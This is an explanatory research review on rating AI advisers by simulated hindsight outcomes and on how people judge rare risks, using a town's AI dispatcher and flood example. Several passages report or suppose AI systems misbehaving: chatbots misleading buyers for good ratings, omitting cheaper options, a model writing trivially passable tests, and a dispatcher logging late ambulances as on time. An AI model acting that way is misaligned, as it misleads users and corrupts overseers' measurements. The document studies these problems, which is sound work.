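*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models show less regard for the truth. This evidence may not be independent, because one of the paper's three datasets is also called Marketplace.

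### Two hundred people and an invented purchase

To see whether real people would notice the difference, Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online and assigned each to one of ten shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and ten used one trained on partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product.

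| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64 percent | 23 percent |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same right after the conversation, so a developer could not have used those ratings to tell which was better.

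The chatbots' replies were written in advance, so people in the same scenario probably read much the same conversation. The significance tests seem to treat these people's responses as independent, which would overstate the certainty of the results. But the differences are large, and the hindsight chatbot consistently did better in scenario-by-scenario comparisons. A bigger limitation is that the purchases were imaginary and the researchers had chosen the requirements. Participants spent about five minutes on the task, and the study counted returning the imaginary product as regret.

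These people tested the finished chatbots, which had been trained on data from the AI judge. In a separate check on the judge, 30 people compared two chatbots in each of ten scenarios. The judge agreed with the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95 percent of the time. But with only ten scenarios, a judge that agreed with the majority 80 percent of the time would still agree in all ten about one time in nine. People also had little to disagree about, because everyone in a scenario had the same requirement, whereas residents judging the town's dispatcher would want different things from it.

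### Whether the simulator has to be accurate

Liang and colleagues claim that the method works even if the outcomes come from the AI's own world model. They reason that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the assistant said to the user, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting the user's expectations. A developer can keep the mistakes independent of the conversation by leaving it out of the simulator's prompt.

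They prove a narrower result about how far ahead the rater has to see. As the simulated period gets longer, a rater's comparisons approach those of somebody who had seen everything that follows. If each step counts γ times as much as the one before, what happens after N steps can account for at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two futures. For a television, one step is nearly enough. For the town, if each year counts 5 percent less than the year before, ten simulated years leave up to 57 percent of the possible difference unseen, and it takes 58 years to bring this below 5 percent. The proof does not account for mistakes in the simulation.

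The argument about independence is sound for what the assistant says about an option, but the assistant also influences which option people choose. Suppose a simulator produces floods in one year out of 2,000 when the true rate is one in 100. Plan B, which actually loses the town about 9 points a year, now appears to gain 0.5. The assistant can benefit from this error without misleading anyone, just by recommending Plan B. An error that always favours the same option would not average out over many runs the way random errors mostly would. Training would make the problem worse by pushing the assistant towards whatever options the simulator overrates most.

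The researchers also tried a weaker simulator, replacing the 70B model with the chatbot's own small model. True utility after PPO was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far above the −0.71 from immediate ratings. This suggests that the method can tolerate ordinary inaccuracy in the simulator. It is weaker evidence that the method can tolerate a consistent bias, which was unlikely to arise in a task where the correct answer was an entry in a table of features.

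The guarantee also fails if the adviser can affect the simulation. A simulator that reads the conversation might generate a flawless year for the town because the adviser had called the system flawless. Using a copy of the adviser as the simulator is safer if the copy stays fixed. If the developer kept training the two together, the adviser could get better ratings by learning things that made the simulated futures rosier.

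An adviser might also get a better rating by changing the rater's values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) presents a mathematical model of people whose values can change and whom an AI can influence, so the same event may receive different scores at different times. It compares eight definitions of alignment and concludes that each either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. In hindsight simulation, the rater reads the advice before she sees the outcome. If the adviser has persuaded her that wanting a human voice in an emergency is sentimental, she may rate the same simulated year more highly. Showing some raters only the outcome would reveal this effect, but those raters could not judge how the adviser had treated the user.

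A chatbot trained on partial hindsight can also omit relevant options. In one of the researchers' examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The racks did adjust, so she had no reason to complain, although her true utility was 0.81 and could have been 1. An adviser in the town could similarly recommend the AI system without mentioning that the town could hire more dispatchers.

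### The opposite approach

Some researchers want to keep outcomes out of the reward altogether. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) worry that an AI agent taking several steps can use the early ones to make the later ones look successful. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and its reward depended partly on passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Farquhar and colleagues instead rewarded each step separately, using an overseer's estimate of how useful it would be later. The resulting model did worse on its own tests but much better on independent ones.

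The two groups disagree less than it seems, because their AI systems can do different things. The shopping chatbot can't change a television, but it can change what the customer expects of it, so forecasts are vulnerable to manipulation. An agent that writes its own tests can change the measured outcome. So could an AI dispatcher that recorded its own response times and learned to log late ambulances as on time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop a model from telling people what they want to hear or remove its incentive to manipulate whoever approves its steps.

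Overseers who rate advice by forecasting its results also mark down good ideas that they don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and recognised it as brilliant only after the game. An overseer scoring it in advance would probably have marked it down.

Rating an AI in hindsight seems the better choice if the AI only gives advice and has no part in producing or reporting the outcomes.

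### Waiting for the real consequences

An earlier workshop version of the paper by Liang and colleagues emphasised delaying people's feedback. Waiting for real consequences removes the need for a simulator, but they take time to appear, and a developer has to know when to ask for the feedback.

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation about a topic such as travel or shopping, then asks again when they open an email that seems related, such as a booking confirmation. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed for 40 of the conversations and fell for 32 of those. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

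The fall in trust was only just significant (p = 0.045) in a study of only eight people, and it was the only significant change among the five qualities the researchers analysed. About 69 percent of the conversations concerned homework, and a related email doesn't prove that anyone acted on the advice. One participant said the repeated questions had made them more critical of the chatbot, so the questions themselves may have caused some of the change.

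Delaying a rating helps only if the rater finds out what happened. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated classifiers on more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. (Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic.) Conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions had a higher approval rate than average. When users had acted on the chatbot's words in ways that didn't fit their values, often with signs of regret, approval was far below average. In a related analysis, some users had sent messages the chatbot drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me". But when users had come to hold false beliefs, approval stayed above average, presumably because they still held those beliefs. A simulated outcome could correct such a rater if the simulator had the facts right.

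Immediate ratings may also do less harm in practice than in the shopping experiment. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, or reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting answers by its scores did not much change the share of disempowering answers on 360 prompts designed to provoke them.

Asking raters to think about the long term takes less work than simulating consequences. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a retrained advice model had a 49.5 percent chance of ranking above the original on immediate preference and 56.3 percent when raters considered which would help more in the longer term. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) suggests that current models fit people's immediate preferences better than long-term goals such as independent reasoning. Raters evidently distinguish between the two questions,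 but they are still forecasting, so the adviser can still influence their answers. The advice study measured no actual outcomes, and raters judged its retrained model somewhat more harmful.

### From televisions to the town

The shopping outcomes were short facts in text, available at once and easy to check. Participants did not experience them in an immersive simulation, so the experiments give no evidence about immersion. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a single simulator query may not be enough for long processes with several stages. They also note that people with different risk tolerances may value the same outcome differently, and suggest tailoring the simulations to individual users.

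Hindsight simulation, as tested, also collects ratings only from the person who received the advice. *Position* (2026), which argues for language models that serve users' long-term well-being, recommends measuring delayed outcomes such as regret, but notes that training on a user's satisfaction leaves effects on other people mostly invisible. In the town example, a satisfied caller would not see that ambulances now reach the village later.

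The experiments didn't test rare disasters either, and the method could make the training data worse in those cases. Suppose one adviser warns of the 1 percent chance of a flood and recommends Plan A, while another recommends Plan B, and the town follows each recommendation in a separate simulation. A rater who sees one simulated year of each will nearly always prefer the second adviser's advice, so the comparison labels leave out the flood risk, as they did when raters compared the plans directly. A rater who saw no simulation could at least have considered the warning. Training on the hindsight ratings would teach the adviser to stop giving that warning.

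## Giving raters both the odds and the experience

A developer who wants to keep the adviser's flood warning in the training data could give raters both the 1 percent figure and the simulated years. Whether this works depends on how people use the odds once they start to see outcomes. They may combine the two, or a run of years without a flood may make them forget the figure. Most of the evidence comes from studies in which researchers gave investors and gamblers "simulated experience", meaning outcomes that a computer draws at random from known odds.

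### When sampling makes odds clearer

Most experiments on the description-experience gap measure choices. Hogarth and Soyer (2011), in *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, instead asked which format leads to more accurate judgments of probability. They call experience "kind" if the outcomes people see reflect the true odds and "wicked" if they mislead. They write that a clear description is better than wicked experience, but that kind experience may be better than a description people can't understand.

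A description can be hard to understand even when all its figures are correct. Suppose 1 percent of calls to the AI dispatcher concern a cardiac arrest, and the system flags 90 percent of those calls and 9 percent of the others. Out of 10,000 calls, it flags 90 real arrests and 891 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of flagged calls are real. Many people who read the percentages would guess a much higher figure. Someone who listened to flagged calls one after another would soon notice that most were false alarms.

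In their first experiment, Hogarth and Soyer gave people with varying statistical training seven well-known probability problems to answer with and without simulated outcomes. In the second, participants interpreted a regression analysis, which estimates how one quantity varies with another, and used it to make investment decisions. Even people with no statistical training judged the probabilities accurately after seeing simulated outcomes, and many preferred this format. In *Experiencing Simulated Outcomes*, a working paper on the same experiments, Soyer attributes the improvement to people's skill at tracking how often things happen when they see them in sequence.

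The flood poses a different problem for raters, because "1 percent a year" is easy to understand but people still give it too much weight. Simulation may help more with a quantity such as the 26 percent chance of at least one flood in 30 years.

A simulation can also teach the wrong lesson about a rare event. Hertwig and Wulff describe a dice game that shows people their odds of winning the South African National Lottery, which are the same as the odds of rolling nine sixes with nine dice, about 1 in 10 million. The game seems to correct people's beliefs about the lottery, presumably because they roll again and again without getting close. Players who conclude that they'll never win are right for practical purposes, but a rater who decides after watching quiet years that the flood will never come is making a mistake that could lead to deaths.

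### Investors who drew their own returns

Hertwig and Wulff describe a study by Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013) in which students at a German university divided $100 between a safe fund and a risky one. Some read the expected return. Others used a "risk tool", in which they chose a split, drew possible returns at random and watched each draw add to a graph. The students who used the tool estimated both the chance of a loss and the expected return more accurately, and they put more money into the risky fund. This was reasonable, since the risky fund earned an average of 8.95 percent a year and the safe one 3.35 percent.

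Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015) came closer to what a developer would do, because they described the distribution of returns to participants before letting them sample from it. Sampling considerably improved participants' understanding of the risk and return. It also led them to reconsider their decisions and choose riskier products, which they did not regret afterwards. Ross (2015), in *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience (Digest Summary)*, adds that people were no less satisfied even when the results were poor.

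But the effect on behaviour may not last. *How Persistent are the Effects of Experience Sampling on Investor Behavior?* (Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger, 2017) found that simulations seemed to change how people perceived risk in the short term but not how they invested over longer periods. People who had only read a description took several rounds of investing to put about as much into the risky asset as people who had used the simulation.

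In *Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?*, Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff (2024) adapted the experiment by Kaufmann and colleagues for 3,804 people online and found no effect. Their groups were about two and a half times as large as those in the original. Participants split their money between a deposit and a stock over 20 rounds, each representing three months. Beforehand, some read a description, some drew single returns, some saw a finished graph of the possible returns, and some used the risk tool. A control group got no help.

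In the first study, the deposit paid 0.83 percent a round and the stock averaged 2.16 percent. In the second, the stock also had a 2 percent chance each round of crashing and losing about 70 percent, which lowered its average return to 0.72 percent and made the deposit the better choice.

| Help before investing | Share put into the stock, no crashes | Share put into the stock, rare crashes |
|---|---|---|
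| None | 52 percent | 53 percent |
| Description | 51 percent | 47 percent |
| Single draws | 50 percent | 52 percent |
| Finished graph | 55 percent | 53 percent |
| Risk tool | 53 percent | 56 percent |

Lejarraga and colleagues conclude that none of the four kinds of help changed how much risk people took or how well they understood it. Rare crashes may be an exception. People who used the risk tool put 56 percent into the stock (confidence interval 52 to 60), while readers put in 47 percent (43 to 51). Simulation may have led people to take more of a risk that was bad for them. But this is one comparison among many, and neither group differed much from the people who got no help.

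The description wasn't ideal either, because the wording that Lejarraga and colleagues quote gives the stock's average return and standard deviation but doesn't mention a crash. Someone who drew 20 single rounds might also not learn that a crash was possible, since there is a 67 percent chance that none of the rounds would include one. The stakes were also low, with average bonuses of £0.42 and £0.27.

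The early studies found that adding simulated outcomes to a description improved people's understanding and led them to take more risk, but the largest study found neither effect. A developer therefore can't assume that simulated outcomes will make raters better informed.

### Odds that people read and then neglect

Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* describes an experiment in which people chose 25 times between losing 1 shekel for sure and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They had read these odds, and from the sixth round on they also saw the outcomes of both options. Before they saw any outcomes, 51 percent chose the sure loss. After only five rounds with outcomes, 65 percent of choices were for the gamble. The two options cost the same on average, so neither choice was a mistake, but experience quickly changed how people responded to a risk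 they had been told about.

Perhaps these people had seen too few outcomes. Yechiam, Rakow and Newell (2015), in *Super-underweighting of rare events with repeated descriptive summaries*, tested what happens when people also get frequent summaries of many outcomes. Students pressed buttons in two areas of a screen, each with 130 buttons. A press in the safe area usually cost 2 pence, but had a 1 in 200 chance of costing 8 pence. A press in the risky area usually cost 1 penny, but had a 1 in 200 chance of costing 200 pence. These odds stayed on the screen for all 200 rounds, and the two areas cost about the same on average.

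One group saw only the results of their own presses. A second group also saw the result of one random button from each area every second round. A third group saw a tally of all 130 buttons in each area, such as how many had lost 1 penny and how many had lost 200. A tally of the risky area had a 48 percent chance of including at least one large loss, so this group saw the rare loss repeatedly.

People who saw the tallies chose the risky area 34 percent more often than those who saw only their own results, even though the tallies should have reminded them of the danger. Among people who saw one random button from each area, the increase was 39 percent. In a second version of the task, where the risky area lost 3 pence half the time, the extra information made almost no difference. So summaries seem to make people reckless when the risky option is usually slightly better and occasionally much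 worse, as Plan B is, but not in general.

Yechiam and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to how many results favour an option than to how large the results are. Someone who sees that 129 buttons did better than the safe area and one did far worse may simply count 129 results against one. The Bradley-Terry model similarly gave Plan B a high score for winning 99 percent of the time. The students took slightly less risk after a tally that included one rare loss, though this result was only marginally significant, and a tally with two or more had no greater effect.

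The pattern also appeared when the risky area was a bad choice. In the third experiment, a rare loss of 300 instead of 200 made the risky area about a quarter more expensive on average, and the extra information still increased risk-taking by 16 to 22 percent. With fewer than 25 people per group, the overall difference was only marginally significant. The researchers also did not test tallies on people who made no choices of their own, and a rater who watches rollouts loses no money and may react differently.

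Yechiam and colleagues compare their results with what happened after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in northern California. As information about where and how often earthquakes occur became public, people insuring their property lowered their estimates of the risk. The usual explanation is that they had overestimated it before.

Hertwig and Wulff report that a warning has more influence before a series of safe experiences than after it, and that even an early warning can lose its effect as safe experiences accumulate. A developer should therefore state the odds before the first rollout, and perhaps again just before the rater gives a judgment. A reminder may not be enough, though, because in the experiments by Yechiam and colleagues the odds stayed on screen throughout.

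### A record of past draws

A record of everything the rater has seen would at least stop her from forgetting it. *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences* (Kopsacheilis, 2017) tested such a record with 118 people. Some read the odds of drawing each of two colours from a virtual deck of cards, while others drew cards for as long as they liked. Everyone then valued a gamble in which one colour paid money, and half of those who had drawn cards could see a table of their draws while valuing it.

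The table had room for 57 draws, and many people stopped when it was full, though they could have kept drawing. People without a table drew more cards when one colour was rare. So the size of a display can determine how much evidence people collect. If raters stopped after 57 simulated years of Plan B, 56 percent of them would never see a flood.

The gap between reading and sampling was smaller when people had the table. When the rare outcome was winning nothing, people with the table did not choose significantly differently from readers, but people without it did. Kopsacheilis also estimated how much weight each group gave to a small chance of winning.

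| True chance of winning | Weight after reading the odds | Weight after sampling, with a table | Weight after sampling, without a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | 16 percent | 11 percent | 9 percent |
| 5 percent | 18 percent | 16 percent | 12 percent |
| 10 percent | 20 percent | 18 percent | 15 percent |

All three groups overweighted the rare win, and those who sampled without a table did so least. The differences between the groups were not significant in an overall test, and the gambles involved only gains. But if the pattern is real, adding a table makes people who sample overweight rare events more, as people who read the odds do. This might still help raters judge the flood, since giving it too much weight is safer than giving it none.

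### Showing floods more often than they happen

These findings suggest three ways to collect judgments about futures. All three are proposals, since none of the experiments above trained an AI system on people's answers.

If a developer simulates years at their true rates, raters spend nearly all their time on uneventful ones. The developer could instead make half the simulated years flood years, tell the raters that floods are far more common in the simulation than in life, and correct for this afterwards. Each score gets a weight, which is the true probability of the outcome divided by its share of the simulated years. For Plan B, a good year gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and a flood year gets 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If raters score 50 good years at +1 and 50 flood years at −1,000, the weighted average is

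(50 × 1.98 × 1 − 50 × 0.02 × 1,000) / 100 = (99 − 1,000) / 100 = −9.01

This is the correct value, and the method is also more precise than simulating years at their true rates. If raters score 100 years simulated at those rates, the average will typically be off by about 10, which is more than the value itself. When exactly half the years are flood years, the only error comes from disagreement among raters. If their flood scores typically differ from the average flood score by 300, the result will be off by about 0.4.

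The method works only when raters give scores. If they instead compare single years of the two plans, Plan B wins half the comparisons in the simulated mixture, so the two plans come out with equal scores. Reweighting to the true probabilities then restores Plan B's 99 percent of wins and its misleading score of 4.6.

The same weights could correct ratings that people give after a simulated outcome. For each piece of advice, the developer would simulate a good year and a flood, have raters score both, and weight the scores 99 to 1. The adviser who warned against Plan B would then be rated higher for the warning, even though Plan B would have gone well in most years.

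One psychological risk of showing so many floods is what Hertwig and Wulff call the mere-presentation effect, in which an event has more psychological impact just because it is presented. A rater who has watched 20 floods may feel that floods are common, whatever odds are on the label. This matters less if she scores only the year in front of her, because the weights account for how often floods happen, but it matters a lot if the developer also asks for her overall verdict on the plan.

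Hertwig and Wulff also describe the hot-stove effect, named after a cat that is burned once and then avoids even cold stoves. The effect can fade. In one study, young drivers drove much more carefully after a severe collision, but their risky driving increased again in the third month. Raters might likewise judge a plan differently an hour after a simulated flood than a week later, so a developer who wants an overall verdict could ask at both times.

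Scores may also change with repetition. The twentieth flood may shock a rater less than the first, or she may score a quiet year too high because she compares it with the flood before it. This is plausible because the order of the contact lenses affected people's values. Giving each rater only one or two floods and recruiting more raters would help, as would varying the order.

A larger problem is that the weights are only as accurate as the probabilities. With these values, Plan B is better if the yearly chance of a flood failure is below 1 in 1,001 and worse if it is above. For a system that has never run during a flood, engineers may be unable to tell 1 in 500 from 1 in 2,000. The developer can at least try other probabilities with the same scores and report where the recommendation changes, which wouldn't be possible if raters had judged the whole plan at once.

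### Valuing each outcome and leaving the odds to arithmetic

The system could also ask the rater only how good or bad each outcome is, without showing her the odds. Health economists do something similar when they calculate quality-adjusted life years. The rater would value a good year, an unchanged year and a flood year, ideally after seeing each one simulated. The system would then multiply each value by its probability and add the results, which gives −9.01 for Plan B.

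The arithmetic is the same as with reweighting, but the rater values a few types of outcome instead of scoring many simulated years. Simulation shows her what each outcome is like, which text may convey poorly, and a model supplies the probabilities. Because she isn't told the probabilities, she cannot overweight or neglect a 1 percent chance. If engineers later halve the failure rate to 1 in 200, the system can update Plan B's value to about −4 without asking anyone again.

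The value of −1,000 is hard to get from raters. A form that runs from −10 to +10 can't record it, and without limits, raters may use numbers differently, so that one rater's −1,000 means the same as another's −50.

Economists often handle this with a gamble. The developer could ask the rater what chance of a flood she would accept in exchange for faster ambulances. If a flood is 1,000 times as bad as a good year is good, and she treats probabilities correctly, she will be undecided at a chance of 1 in 1,001. But if she overweights small probabilities according to the formula from prospect theory, she will be undecided at about 1 in 22,000. If the developer took that answer literally, he would value the flood at about −22,000 and Plan B at about −220 instead of −9.01.

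This is worse than the −39 from raters who read the odds and scored the plan, because the formula exaggerates the odds more as they get smaller. The formula may not hold for odds this small, though. Yechiam and colleagues quote Kahneman and Tversky's warning that "highly unlikely events are either ignored or overweighted". If the rater ignores any risk below 1 in 500, she will accept the gamble until the odds of a flood reach 1 in 500, and the flood will seem only about 500 times as bad as a good year is good.

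The developer could avoid odds by asking how many years of faster ambulances would make up for one flood. But nobody can picture a thousand such years, and some raters will say that no number of them makes up for the deaths. The developer could also build up to the flood in steps. A rater might say that one late ambulance after a serious car crash cancels out ten good years, that a hospital fire is as bad as ten such crashes, and that the flood is as bad as ten fires. But errors multiply across the steps. If ten is the right answer at each step, the flood comes out at −1,000. Answers that are each 30 percent too high would put it at about −2,200, and answers that are each 30 percent too low would put it at about −340.

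Even errors of that size wouldn't change the decision in this example, because Plan B is worse whenever the flood's harm exceeds 99. So the developer may not need an exact value. It might be enough to ask whether one flood outweighs 99 good years, which amounts to comparing a century of each plan.

Separating values from probabilities also assumes that a plan is worth the average of its outcomes. Some people would pay more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of catastrophe, which isn't necessarily a mistake. Residents may also dislike living with a risk even in years when nothing happens, and a simulated quiet year wouldn't show this. A developer could add this worry to the simulated year, but the rater would then need to know the odds to judge how worried people would be.

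Someone also has to list the outcomes, and the system will treat anything missing from the list as impossible. A longer list creates a different problem, because people judge a risk to be more likely when it is broken down into its components, according to research described by Hertwig and Wulff. An expert who is asked separately about failures during floods, fires and power cuts may therefore give a higher total than one who is asked about failures in general. The developer has to choose the level of detail before asking for the odds.

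### Asking the same rater twice

The remaining proposal is to show each rater both the text and the simulation, record her verdict after each, and ask her why it changed. In a similar experiment, Bradbury and colleagues (2015) had people make investment decisions before and after sampling returns, but the aim was to study the decisions, not to train anything with them.

The developer could use raters' reasons for changing their judgments to decide how to respond. Suppose a rater accepts the AI dispatcher after reading about it but rejects it after the simulated call. If she says she hadn't realised that callers can't reach a human, the text left out something important, and the developer should add it. If she says the paramedic seemed callous, the scene has misled her, and the developer should correct it. If she says she had forgotten about the 5 percent chance of failure, the developer can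 remind her and ask again. A change that remains after these steps is more likely to reflect what she values.

The developer would have to vary the order of the formats, since order affected people's answers to the simulated trolley dilemmas. People also sometimes change their answers to controversial questions when asked again, as they did in the kidney study. To measure those changes and subtract them from any apparent effect of the simulation, the developer would need a group that reads the same text twice.

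People's explanations may be unreliable. The students who rode in simulated cars often failed to recognise their own driving style, and a rater may not know that the sunny kitchen influenced her. She may also refuse to change a verdict she has just given because she wants to seem consistent. The developer could check her reasons against experiments on other raters. If many say the paramedic put them off, a new group could see the same scene with a different paramedic.

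### A trial with a clinic's phone line

None of these proposals shows whether judgments based on text, simulation or both come closest to what people think once they live with a change. A trial could test this with an upcoming change that is small enough to simulate well. Suppose a group of medical clinics plans to replace its receptionists with an AI system that books appointments by phone, and one clinic has already tried it. That clinic's records show that most callers get through faster, but in 2 percent of calls the system gives an urgent patient an appointment weeks away.

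Researchers could recruit patients two months before their clinic switches and randomly assign them to three groups. One would read a description that includes the 2 percent figure. Another would make ten simulated calls, with outcomes drawn at their true rates, without seeing the figure. The third would read the description and then make the calls. With enough patients, a fourth group could make calls in which failures were more frequent and labelled as such.

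All the patients would say whether they wanted the system, how satisfied they expected to be after a month and after a year, and how often they thought it would fail. The researchers would ask them the same questions again a month and a year after the switch. The later date would give patients time to adapt. A comparison with clinics that switch later would show how much opinions of such systems had changed for other reasons.

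If the first verdict matched the later one for 60 percent of readers and 70 percent of people given both formats, the researchers would need about 360 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If a third of the patients dropped out during the year, they would have to recruit about 1,600 for the three groups.

Patients' opinions after a year can't be the only standard, because most patients won't have experienced a failure. Someone who calls five times a year has a 90 percent chance of never getting a badly wrong appointment, so she may be as content as the residents near Vesuvius, and for the same reason. The researchers should also compare the failure rate each patient expects with the clinics' records. At the end, they could show patients the full record, including what happened to the people whose appointments came too late, and ask for a final verdict.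 If patients who had read the odds beforehand were closer to that final verdict, while those who had only made calls were closer to their own opinion after a year, the better method would depend on which standard the developer cares about.

The trial could then test which group's answers are most useful for training AI. The researchers would fit a separate reward model to each group's answers about several versions of the system, such as one that lets callers ask for a human and one that doesn't. They would check which model best predicts what patients at other clinics think of their version after a year.
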